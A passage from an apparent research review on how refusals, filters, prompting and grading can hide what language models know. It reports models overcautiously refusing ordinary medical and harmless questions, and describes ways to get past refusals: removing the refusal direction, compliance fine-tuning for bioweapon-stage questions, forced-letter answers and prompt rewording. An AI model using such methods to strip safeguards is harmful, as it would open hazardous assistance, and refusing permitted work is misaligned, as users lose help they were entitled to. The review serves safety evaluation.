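# When a low score on knowledge questions hides what a language model knows

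## What does it mean for a model to know more than its score shows?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which end up storing many facts, such as capitals, birthdays and drug interactions. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, so the model can use it without a search engine. They measure it by asking the model a set of questions and counting the right answers.

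People usually take a low score to mean that the model lacks the knowledge. They are often right, and there is a decent theoretical reason to expect this, but in some well-measured cases the weights contained the fact and the test did not bring it out. Such mistakes matter in safety work because a developer who sees a model fail questions on dangerous biology may decide that it needs fewer safeguards.

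### Scoring a factual test

SimpleQA, a set of short questions from OpenAI, is a typical test. One of its questions is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" A second language model compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) reports that the test's creators read 300 marked replies and disagreed with two of the marks.

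Each answer is marked correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model can be scored in more than one way. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. "Correct given attempted" is the share it gets right among the questions it tries to answer. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two and equals 2c / (2c + 2i + n), for c correct, i incorrect and n unattempted answers. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) put 800 SimpleQA questions to GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, at its minimum reasoning setting. It got 20.1% right and 24.5% wrong, and left 55.4% unanswered. Its accuracy was therefore 20%, its "correct given attempted" 45% and its F-score 28%. Someone who sees only the 20% can't tell whether the model guesses badly or declines to answer most questions.

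Good test writers choose questions whose answers a model has had a fair chance to learn. In FACTS Parametric, another question set, every answer must appear in Wikipedia, be the only right one and not change over time (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025). Test writers still make mistakes. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) rebuilt OpenAI's test as a cleaner set of 1,000 questions, partly because some of the original reference answers were wrong.

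A model's score can depend heavily on how strictly its answers are graded. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, graded an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on questions that people had typed into Google. The model scored 6.0% when its answer had to match the reference exactly. It scored 30.7% when another model first extracted the answer from the surrounding text and the extracted answer only had to contain the reference. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem, but a model that knows nothing can still score about 25% by guessing among four options.

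### Why better prompting usually adds little

Ma and Hewitt also measured how much adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raises scores. They tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate text before they answer, on two sets of factual questions. The average gain was 0.8 percentage points. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four, went from 90.8% to 91.5% on trivia and from 57.0% to 58.1% on the Google questions.

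Other comparisons gave similar results. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice sets, some of which test mathematics or reasoning more than knowledge. On four models that already reason, no technique beat asking the question plainly. Most techniques scored within 0.51 points of the plain question, and one, in which the model first writes its own background document, scored 2.95 points lower. Models running without reasoning gained 3.9 to 4.7 points from prompts that asked them to reason. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, found that step-by-step prompting left accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic test, almost unchanged unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

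Results differ on tasks in which a model acts over many steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a set of real software bugs with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort.

The small gains on facts make sense. Someone stuck on an algebra problem can get further by working longer, because the problem contains what they need, but someone who has never come across a minor composer's birthday cannot work it out from the question. On this view, a fact is either in the model's weights or not, and rewording the question does not change that.

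Zhao and colleagues turn the intuition into a theorem. They consider arbitrary facts, which no general pattern predicts, and any procedure that queries a fixed model as often as it likes but receives nothing from outside. For a given question, let A be the right answer, M the trained model and R the final response. Then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. With m equally likely candidate answers, the chance of a wrong response is at least 1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m. Take a birthday, with 365 candidates, and a model that has no information about it. The bound comes to 88% wrong. (It is a loose bound: a blind guesser would be wrong 99.7% of the time.)

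The ceiling on the right-hand side of the inequality depends on the information that the weights hold, which a plain score does not measure. Zhao and colleagues separate questions on which the model lacks the information from questions on which it has the information but fails to extract it. Their GPT-5 figures look like a case of the latter. With reasoning set to "low" instead of the minimum, accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.1% to 41.4%. The model had no search tool, so apart from lucky guesses, the extra right answers had to come from the weights. Ma and Hewitt found a smaller effect when they forced models to answer without reasoning, with accuracy falling by 6.9 points on average. Prompts therefore add so little to a reasoning model partly because reasoning has already produced the larger gain.

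### Stored, retrieved, stated

To score on a factual question, a model must have the fact stored in its weights, retrieve it in response to the question, and give it as its answer. A failure at any of these steps produces the same score of zero.

What a model stores depends mostly on pretraining, the long first stage of training, which adjusts the model's weights to make each next piece of an enormous body of text more probable. Developers then use post-training to turn this text predictor into an assistant. One main method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example questions with the wanted answers. SFT minimises the average of −log p(y | x), where x is the question and y the wanted answer. Another main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Developers use such methods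 to teach a model how to behave, how to format answers and when to refuse, so post-training strongly affects what the model will state.

A model can fail to retrieve a fact it knows even when nobody intends it to. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can name the club where Oasis played their first gig but cannot name the band when given the club. A model can also fail to state what it knows because of how an instruction is worded. Zhao and colleagues told their models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then declined to answer more than 80% of the questions, and the researchers had to drop the instruction for those two models.

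The *default score* is a model's accuracy when testers question it as released, with no special effort to raise the result. *Elicitation* is any method that aims to make a model show an ability it already has, from rewording the prompt to fine-tuning. *Headroom* is the difference between the default score and the best score that elicitation reaches without teaching the model the answers. Headroom depends heavily on the starting point. GPT-5 has at least 21 points of headroom on SimpleQA when measured from minimal reasoning, but very little that more thinking can reach when measured from low reasoning effort. From that level, its F-score stayed near 52% while its reasoning grew tenfold.

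An *encoded fact* is one that the model's weights store, and the evidence for it is that the model reproduces the fact in at least one condition. A *recall failure* is an error in which the model encodes a fact but does not produce it when asked. *Suppressed knowledge* is encoded knowledge that later training taught the model not to state. If guessing is ruled out, one clear success shows that a fact is encoded, but even a hundred failures don't show that it is missing, because the model might still produce it if the question were worded differently.

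### Exhibiting and possessing

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studies models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. It draws a similar distinction for abilities in general, between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs that represent the task. It possesses the capability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, which cannot itself supply the capability. For example, in a test of translating single words from French to English, the prompt may tell the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French-English dictionary.

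For factual questions, the equivalent of the dictionary is a passage that contains the answer. Other cues are less clear-cut. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, so a correct pick shows that the model can recognise the fact, which is weaker evidence of knowledge than producing it unaided. A hint that narrows the field from a thousand candidates to three also supplies part of the answer. How much a cue may give away is a judgement call that has to be made separately for each method.

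Greenblatt and colleagues admit that their definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since an undiscovered prompt may elicit it. They also exclude abilities that only fine-tuning reveals, although those matter once a user has the weights or access to fine-tuning. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a stricter definition, under which a capability is present only if average performance across a range of prompts stays clearly above a baseline. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering the model can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. If a model recalls a fact in response to only one odd cue in fifty, it would know the fact by Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, but that knowledge would be at best latent by the newer one. The older definition is more useful for judging what a determined user could extract.

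### Rare answers and many samples

Even with a fixed prompt, a model's answer can vary. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose "Canberra" splits into "Can" and "berra". If the model gives "Can" a probability of 0.6 after a question about Australia's capital, and then gives "berra" 0.9, the answer has probability 0.54. Testers often take the most likely token at each step, which is called greedy decoding. If a wrong one-token answer has probability 0.4 and the right one has 0.3, greedy decoding always picks the wrong one, and the score doesn't reflect the probability the model gave the right answer.

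The alternative is to sample, drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and to do it repeatedly. If the right answer has probability p, one sample misses it with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them is right, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An answer with a 0.1% chance of appearing in a single reply has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 replies.

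Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, drew 128 answers to each of their factual questions. They warn against treating zero correct answers as proof that the model lacks the fact. By the same arithmetic, if each answer had a 0.1% chance of being correct (p = 0.001), about 88% of such batches would contain no correct answer.

However, pass@k credits a model with a correct answer that the model may be unable to pick out from its other samples. When Yang and colleagues took the most frequent of 32 samples as the answer, accuracy barely changed. Guessing can also produce a high pass@k. A model that has no idea of someone's birthday and spreads its guesses evenly over the year will hit the right date in about 94% of batches of 1,000. Ten random picks on a four-option question have the same chance of including the right answer. Pass@k is therefore evidence of knowledge only to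 the extent that it exceeds what guessing would give.

### What counts as a counterexample

We can conclude that a model knows more than its low default score shows only if some method raises the score by a large amount and could not have done so by teaching the model the answers. A new prompt usually adds only a point or two, which is too little to support that conclusion. The grading must also stay the same, because changing it can move the score even when the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Preet and colleagues found that one prompting technique gained or lost more than 30 points depending on whether their software read the first or the last answer block in the reply.

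The condition about teaching matters most when the method is further training. If the training examples include the tested facts, a high score afterwards shows only that the model can learn them. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues searched for test questions that resembled training questions, asked another model whether both relied on the same fact, and removed those that did. Training on other people's birthdays can't teach a model a particular composer's birthday, so a higher score on the remaining questions suggests that the facts were already in the model's weights. Training on a test's format could still raise the score by teaching the model patterns in the answers. Six of the ten multiple-choice sets that Preet and colleagues used had lopsided answer keys, and a model could gain on those by learning which letter is most often correct.

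## How much knowledge does refusal training hide?

Developers train chat models to refuse requests that could help someone cause harm. They do this mostly in post-training, after the model has already learned a great deal of biology, chemistry and computer security, so a model can refuse a question even though its weights hold the answer. Many tests give a refusal no credit, like a wrong answer. Refusals are easier to notice than the other causes of a misleadingly low score, because evaluators can count them.

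### How a refusal enters a score

If a model attempts a share a of the questions and gets a share p of those right, then

score = a × p.

Take an invented example. A test has 100 questions. The model refuses 40 of them and gets 48 of the other 60 right, so its score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. We would like to know what it would score if it answered everything. Let q be the share of the refused questions that it would get right. The full score is then

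a × p + (1 − a) × q.

The test gives no information about q, the share of refused questions the model would have answered correctly. The model's score if it had answered every question could therefore be anywhere from 48% (if q is 0) to 88% (if q is 1). The width of this range always equals the refusal rate.

The accuracy on attempted questions, 80%, is only a guess at what the model knows, because it assumes that q equals p. The 40 questions were not a random sample, and the refused questions may be harder or cover subjects that were less common in the model's training data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for GPT-OSS, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. A model like that might refuse questions on dangerous pathogens and also know less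 about them than about the rest of biology.

A model can refuse some kinds of question much more often than others. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave models 200 biological sequences to screen, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences. About three quarters of the 111 sequences it did screen were therefore harmless, so its accuracy on those 111 is a poor guide to how accurate it would have been on all 200.

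On a four-option test, a model that guessed at random would get about 10 of the 40 refused questions right. If the model in the example stopped refusing and its score rose from 48% to 58%, the increase would not be evidence of hidden knowledge.

Publishing a and p separately avoids some of these mistakes. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) does so, under the names coverage and precision, for GPT-4o on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills on which a model may decline to answer. When GPT-4o got access to a tool that searches the scientific literature, its precision rose from 49.0% to 54.0% and its coverage fell from 70.2% to 64.8%. Its accuracy went from 35.2% to 35.3%. Someone who saw only the accuracy would think that the tool had done nothing. (The comparison is slightly rough, since the runs with the tool used about 80% of the questions.)

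### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The attempt rate *a* is hard to measure because many replies fall between an answer and a refusal. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three judges sorted models' replies to biology research prompts. They rated 52.8% of replies as full compliance, 15.8% as partial compliance and about 30% as refusals. The attempt rate is 53% if partial answers are excluded and 69% if they are counted. Haas and colleagues had a similar problem with ordinary trivia, where graders sometimes disagreed about whether a model had attempted the question.

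Refusal rates also vary widely between models, from under 1% to about 95% on identical prompts in *RefusalBench*. They can also change within weeks. *BioTIER* (2026), which measures how models respond to risky biology prompts, retested four models weeks after their first runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal score rose by 28 points and GPT-5.5's fell by 15. If a knowledge test counted refusals as errors, changes of that size could make it look as if a model had gained or lost knowledge of biology.

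Models also refuse some harmless questions. In safety tests reported in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's open-weight model Beam complied with 81.5% of harmless requests, so nearly a fifth did not get a straightforward answer.

Evaluators have dealt with refusals in different ways. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), a test of work with pathogen genomes, leaves refusals out of its pass rate but reports their number. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry test, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 two scores, one that counts refusals as wrong and one in which Claude Opus 5 answers the questions Fable 5 refused. A chemist choosing a system may want the second score, but it can't show what Fable 5 knows because it includes Opus 5's answers.

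### Claude Fable 5 on medical questions

The most detailed figures come from Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. They gave Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, eight sets of medical questions and recorded refusals separately from errors. They asked for answers without extended reasoning and marked them against fixed answer keys. For comparison, they also tested GPT-5 and two older Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

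Three of the sets consisted of text questions, and Fable 5 refused a moderate share of them. The last column of the table adds the refusal rate to the score, which gives an upper bound because it counts every refused question as correct.

| Test | Refused | Score, refusals counted as wrong | Accuracy on answered questions | Highest possible full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 97% |
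| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 85% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 70% |

On MedQA, Fable 5 scored about 15 points below Opus 4.8, which refused almost nothing and got 95.0%. Those two scores alone would suggest that Anthropic's newer model knew less medicine than its older one. PubMedQA is weaker evidence about stored knowledge, because each question comes with the research abstract needed to answer it.

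Okonkwo and colleagues also checked whether the refused questions were hard. Fable 5 missed 258 MedQA questions, counting refusals, and the other three models all answered the same 215 of those correctly. Only 36 of the 258 misses were wrong answers, so every other model correctly answered at least 179 of the 222 refused questions. Fable 5 very probably knew most of them too, in which case its full score would be close to the top of its range. The check works less well on MedXpertQA because the other models got only about half of those questions right, so there would be few questions, refused or not, that all three answered correctly.

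When a model refuses almost every question, there are too few answers to estimate what it knows. RareBench asks for a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, and Fable 5 refused 1,115 of its 1,122 cases. Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the prompt to remove the statement that the model was assisting a doctor, then reran the refused cases. Fable 5 answered 104 of them, and its first diagnosis was right in 39.4%. This can't be fairly compared with the other models' scores of 20.9% to 27.7%, because those cover the full set and the 104 cases are only the ones Fable 5 didn't refuse. Across both runs, Fable 5 gave 45 correct first diagnoses, so its score on the full set could be anywhere from 4%, if it would have got every unanswered case wrong, to 94%, if it would have got them all right.

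It isn't clear that refusal training caused these refusals. A company that serves a model online can also run a separate filter that blocks certain questions or replies. Of the 305 refused MedXpertQA questions, 266 came back with no text. The other 39 replies contained substantial clinical reasoning, but the system still marked them as refusals. Both patterns look more like a filter than a model declining in its own words. Anthropic describes a filter for dangerous biology and chemistry, but the refused questions were mostly ordinary medical material, and Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish what blocked them.

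Filters seem to be common in this kind of testing. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) counted blocks by the provider's filter separately from refusals by the model across 107 biosecurity tasks. In most of the set-ups tested, the filter accounted for more of the refusals than the model did. A block and a refusal lower the score by the same amount. However, knowledge behind a filter does not count as suppressed here, because the model was not trained to withhold it and anyone who obtained the weights would not face the filter.

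### Removing refusals from open-weight models

Researchers who have a model's weights don't need to guess at q. They can remove the refusals and ask the questions again.

One way to get past refusal is to fine-tune the model until it complies, using examples of compliant answers or rewards for compliance. The other is to change the model's internal activations as it processes a request. Activations are the long list of numbers that each layer of the network produces, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models. In each model, they found one direction in this space that largely controlled refusal. Removing this direction, which researchers call ablation, made the models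 comply with most harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga can be dangerous.

Ablation also reduces refusals in newer models that reason before answering. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), ablation cut GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts from 93.4% to 3.5%.

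Ablation has one clear advantage over fine-tuning for measuring hidden knowledge. It needs no example answers, so it can't teach the model the facts on the test, whereas fine-tuning on detailed answers to dangerous questions could.

OpenAI's work on GPT-OSS-120B is the clearest case of refusals making a knowledge score useless. One of its tests, Gryphon Free Response, consists of long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while human experts scored about 20%. With a = 0, the bounds run from 0% to 100%, so the score didn't show how much the model knew. Wallace and colleagues then trained the model to comply, trained it further on biology and gave it a web browser, after which it scored higher than the experts.

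We can't count all of that gain as hidden knowledge, because the browser and the biology training also helped. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement on their biology tests partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability. The extra training data included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, so a high WMDP score afterwards would have been weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

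In the same study, the released model refused a substantial share of questions on only one of OpenAI's four in-house biology tests, because most of them don't ask for anything explicitly malicious. It never refused on the cybersecurity tests, and removing refusals brought no meaningful benefit there. How much knowledge refusal training hides therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the questions sound, and the same model can score zero on one biology test and get a score on another that nearly reflects what it knows.

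Measuring how much knowledge refusals hide requires the released model's score and refusal rate, plus the score of a refusal-free version on the same knowledge questions. Few evaluations publish all three. Safety researchers tend to publish refusal rates, while researchers who remove refusals tend to test the resulting model on general benchmarks. We therefore have good evidence that refusals can hide a lot of knowledge, but no typical figure for how much.

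### Missing knowledge or damage?

A model may still give wrong answers after its refusals are removed. It may never have known those facts, or the removal procedure may have damaged it.

General benchmarks contain little that a model would refuse, so a lower score after refusals are removed suggests damage to the model. Arditi and colleagues compared scores before and after ablation for the largest model in each of five families. The changes ranged from −1.4 to +0.1 points on MMLU and from −0.7 to +1.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wallace and colleagues used fine-tuning instead, and brought GPT-OSS's refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero while keeping its performance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

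TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, was the exception. All five models scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on it after ablation. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to topics that models refuse. The models may have become more willing to go along with a false claim without losing any facts, so I would not read this drop as lost knowledge.

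The damage is small partly because researchers screen the directions they might remove. Arditi and colleagues tried many candidates and preferred ones that changed the model's other behaviour little. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) describes the same kind of screening and reports that Llama-3.1-8B kept its general abilities after ablation. A direction chosen less carefully could do more damage. The 2024 figures also come from chat models that did not write out long reasoning before answering. In models that do, a small disturbance at each step could add up over thousands of steps.

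Benchmarks can completely miss the side effects of removing a model's refusal direction. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared two open models with publicly available versions that had this direction removed. The original models had made 10,800 decisions on the test task without a single refusal, so any difference between the versions had to be a side effect. The decisions differed measurably, and how they shifted varied from model to model. The task measured inclinations rather than knowledge, but the design would work well for factual tests too.

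To apply it, an evaluator would look at the questions that the original model answered willingly. In the invented example, the model got 48 of 60 attempted questions right. Suppose that after ablation it still gets 48 of those 60 right, and also gets 20 of the 40 it used to refuse. There is no sign of damage, so it probably doesn't know or can't recall the answers to the other 20, and its full score is 68%. If it instead got only 42 of the original 60, ablation would have damaged its ability to answer some questions, and its score of 20 out of 40 would probably be too low as well.

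### Why multiple-choice tests show less hidden knowledge

Evaluators often measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) put these questions to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with and without the answer options. Without the options, Llama refused in 3,713 of 36,680 replies (about 10%) and Qwen in about 1%. When the models had to reply with a letter, both answered almost every question, including questions they usually refused without the options.

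A multiple-choice score from such a model already includes the knowledge that refusals would hide on an open test, so removing the refusals should barely change it. Epifantsev and colleagues confirmed this on Llama. When they removed the refusal direction, the model became less likely to refuse the open questions, but the probability it gave to the correct letter stayed essentially the same. This is one of the few tests that used the same hazardous-knowledge questions before and after the edit, and it showed neither hidden knowledge nor damage.

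The experiment also provides rare evidence about q. Llama's multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions it usually refused in open form as on questions it never refused, and in some subjects it was higher on the refused ones. The refused questions were therefore not noticeably harder for this model, so its accuracy on attempts is a reasonable estimate of its full score. But picking the right option is easier than producing the answer unaided, so Llama might have done worse on the same questions in open form.

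The instruction to reply with a single letter suppressed Llama's refusals. Epifantsev and colleagues took questions that Llama mostly refused in open form but got right as multiple choice. When they showed it the options without that instruction, the word that usually opens a refusal had a probability of about 0.5. Adding the instruction cut this to about 0.05. Only telling the model that the question was multiple choice left much of the refusal in place.

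To see why, the researchers estimated the model's most likely next word at each layer. On open questions the tendency to refuse built up gradually over many layers, whereas on multiple-choice questions a letter became Llama's most likely answer within a few middle layers and the refusal never developed. Switching off ten of the components that contribute most to choosing a letter raised the probability of a refusal only from under 1% to about 5% in Llama, and refusals did not return in Qwen. The effect of the instruction is well established for these two models, but the explanation is less certain.

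Multiple-choice tests don't always avoid refusals. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which is multiple choice. A filter that screens questions could explain this, because it can block a question regardless of the answer format.

### When a model answers "I don't know"

Some researchers use "abstention" for every kind of declined question. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) includes replies that decline because of possible harm and those that decline because the model is unsure. SimpleQA counts both as "not attempted". Estimates of hidden knowledge need to separate the two, because a model that declines when it is unsure will tend to skip the questions it would get wrong.

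At minimum reasoning, GPT-5 left 55.4% of the questions in SimpleQA unanswered, so it could have scored anywhere from 20% to 76% if it had answered them all. Its 45% accuracy on the questions it attempted is probably too high an estimate of that score if it skipped the ones it was least sure about.

A direct test would force the model to answer the questions it had skipped. SimpleQA would suit this well because a blind guess at a name or date is nearly always wrong, so most of the extra right answers would reflect knowledge. The closest experiment used true/false logic puzzles instead. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models 1,000 such puzzles, each with a definite answer. The models could first choose only "True" or "False", and then "Unknown" was added. With the extra option, they chose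 "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their average accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%.

Ling and colleagues then took the puzzles on which the models had chosen "Unknown" and removed the option again. The models got about 66% of these right. Their accuracy works out at about 91% on the puzzles they had answered when "Unknown" was available. The skipped puzzles were clearly harder here, so estimating the full score from accuracy on attempted puzzles would have given a figure that was far too high.

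Some of the 66% must also be luck, because a coin flip gets half of all true/false questions right. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, with a chance g of being right. Its forced accuracy is then

f = k + (1 − k) × g, so k = (f − g) / (1 − g).

With f = 0.66 and g = 0.5, k is 0.32. By this simple estimate, the model could solve about a third of the puzzles it skipped, and roughly half of its correct forced answers were lucky guesses. The split into knowing and guessing is crude, because a model can lean towards the right answer without being sure of it.

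Ling and colleagues see their results as evidence that models abstain on puzzles they can solve. They argue that the reasoning often reaches the right answer before the model writes "Unknown". But when a separate program read the reasoning behind these "Unknown" responses, it found the right conclusion in 40.6% of them and the wrong one in 37.4%, a split close to chance. They have stronger evidence that the extra option itself causes much of the abstention. When they replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean", the models chose that word almost as often, and one model's output described it as a placeholder for uncertainty.

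Adding the same "Unknown" option made little difference on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. On MMLU and MedQA, the three models chose it at most 2.5% of the time, and their scores never fell by more than 2.9 points.

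## Do censored models know the facts they deny?

Some models give confident false answers to sensitive questions rather than refusing, even though they sometimes answer the same questions correctly. Open-weight models from several Chinese developers do this on subjects that the Chinese government censors. When asked how policies in Xinjiang have affected Uyghur culture, Alibaba's Qwen3 usually gives an answer that resembles a government statement about protecting Uyghur traditions, but it occasionally answers truthfully.

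In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) took the models' occasional truthful answers as a sign that the models store the facts but were trained to say something else. The researchers then measured how many more facts they could get the models to state without supplying any themselves.

### Why censored models make a useful test

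Researchers often study hidden knowledge in models they have built for the purpose. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a particular piece of knowledge without stating it. Password-locked models are also artificial. The builder of such a model knows exactly what knowledge is hidden, but planted knowledge may be unusually easy to find, so a technique that uncovers it may fail on a model whose hidden knowledge arose another way.

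Nobody planted the falsehoods in Qwen3 for an experiment, so a technique's success on Qwen3 is better evidence that it works on real products. But outsiders have to infer from the model's answers which facts it stores.

Censorship also varies between Chinese developers. The online summary of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports censorship in the Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax families, while GLM, MiMo and Kimi models scored high on the same questions without any special technique.

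### Questions, facts and grading

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the Great Leap Forward. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and a second model scored the answers on a scale where 0 meant false, 50 a refusal and 100 correct. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, tuned their techniques on ten of them and tested on the other 90. Because they picked questions that Qwen3-32B tends to answer falsely, the results don't show how often it states falsehoods about Chinese politics in general.

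To establish the facts, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, each question 20 times and split its answers into single claims. They kept a claim if it appeared in at least three answers and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged it correct. This gave more than 1,500 facts, for example that Liu Xiaobo helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms. Because models did the checking, a few of these claims may be wrong.

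For each technique, the tested model answered every question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash then marked whether each answer stated a fact, left it out or contradicted it. By default, Qwen3-32B stated 45% of the facts in an average answer, and 37% of its answers contradicted at least one. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (the 8B model below), stated 14%, and 45% of its answers contradicted at least one. GPT-4.1 mini itself stated only 82% of the facts in an average answer, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100%.

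Reasoning barely helped. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B stated 48% of the facts and the 8B model stated 13%. By contrast, a little more reasoning doubled GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA.

### What each technique brought out

The table gives the share of facts the model stated in an average answer and across all ten answers. In the ten-answer columns, a fact counts if the model stated it more often than contradicted it.

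| Technique | Qwen3-32B, one answer | Qwen3-32B, ten answers | 8B model, one answer | 8B model, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 44.9% | 68.8% | 14.1% | 26.5% |
| Few-shot prompting | 72.3% | 85.9% | 33.7% | 49.7% |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 61.8% | 84.9% | 23.0% | 39.5% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 61.2% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 42.5% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 57.2% | 76.1% | 17.3% | 26.9% |
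| Honesty fine-tuning | 55.4% | 77.3% | 52.3% | 73.2% |
| Text without the chat format | 53.5% | 85.1% | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 52.3% | 77.4% | 21.5% | 36.7% |
| Starting the user's next message | 46.6% | 53.6% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

The best technique raised the average score of Qwen3-32B's answers by 27 points and the 8B model's by 38. These gains are far larger than the point or two that better prompting usually adds on factual questions. Telling the 8B model to act as a neutral encyclopedia added only 3 points and raised its refusal rate from 18% to 35%.

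Casademunt and colleagues consider few-shot prompting, text without the chat format and honesty fine-tuning the most reliable of these methods. None of them gives the model the censored facts, so something else must explain why they work.

### Why the techniques work without supplying the facts

Post-training conversations contain special markers that show where each turn begins. If censorship training acted mainly on the assistant's turns, it may have less effect on text without these markers. The researchers therefore had the model continue what looked like part of an ordinary document. The text contained the question, an evasive reply from "a censored Chinese AI system" and a note that a more objective AI would answer differently, and it broke off where that second answer would begin. The share of Qwen3-32B's answers with a contradiction fell from 37% to 17%. The answers also stated more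 facts, but this is weaker evidence because they were longer and had room for more.

The document gives the model a hint by implying that the official account is wrong. A model that knew nothing about Falun Gong could guess that an "unbiased" answer should mention persecution. It would be much less likely to guess that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired Charter 08. The totals include both kinds of fact, so some of the gain from this technique may come from guessing.

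Few-shot prompting contains no such hint. The researchers began the conversation with 16 questions from TruthfulQA and the model's own correct answers. Qwen3-32B also became notably more honest when the conversation began with ordinary chat exchanges instead, so most of the effect seems to come from having a long conversation, whatever its topic. The researchers suggest that the censorship may be weaker after several turns than on a single question. The benefit shrank when they used 32 examples.

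Honesty fine-tuning uses conversations in which a model has already answered a question, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The user then asks whether that answer was fully honest and unbiased, and training rewards a truthful assessment. The conversations cover everyday matters such as preparing for an English exam. After this training, the 8B model stated 73% of the facts across ten answers, up from 26.5%, even though the training had nothing to do with Chinese politics.

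The honesty in the examples may not have caused all of this. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful. The benefit disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote the Alpaca answers, which suggests that the original answers may have passed on something from the uncensored model that wrote them. This explanation doesn't fit the honesty fine-tuning in the table, because a censored model, Qwen3-32B, wrote its training answers.

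### Larger models

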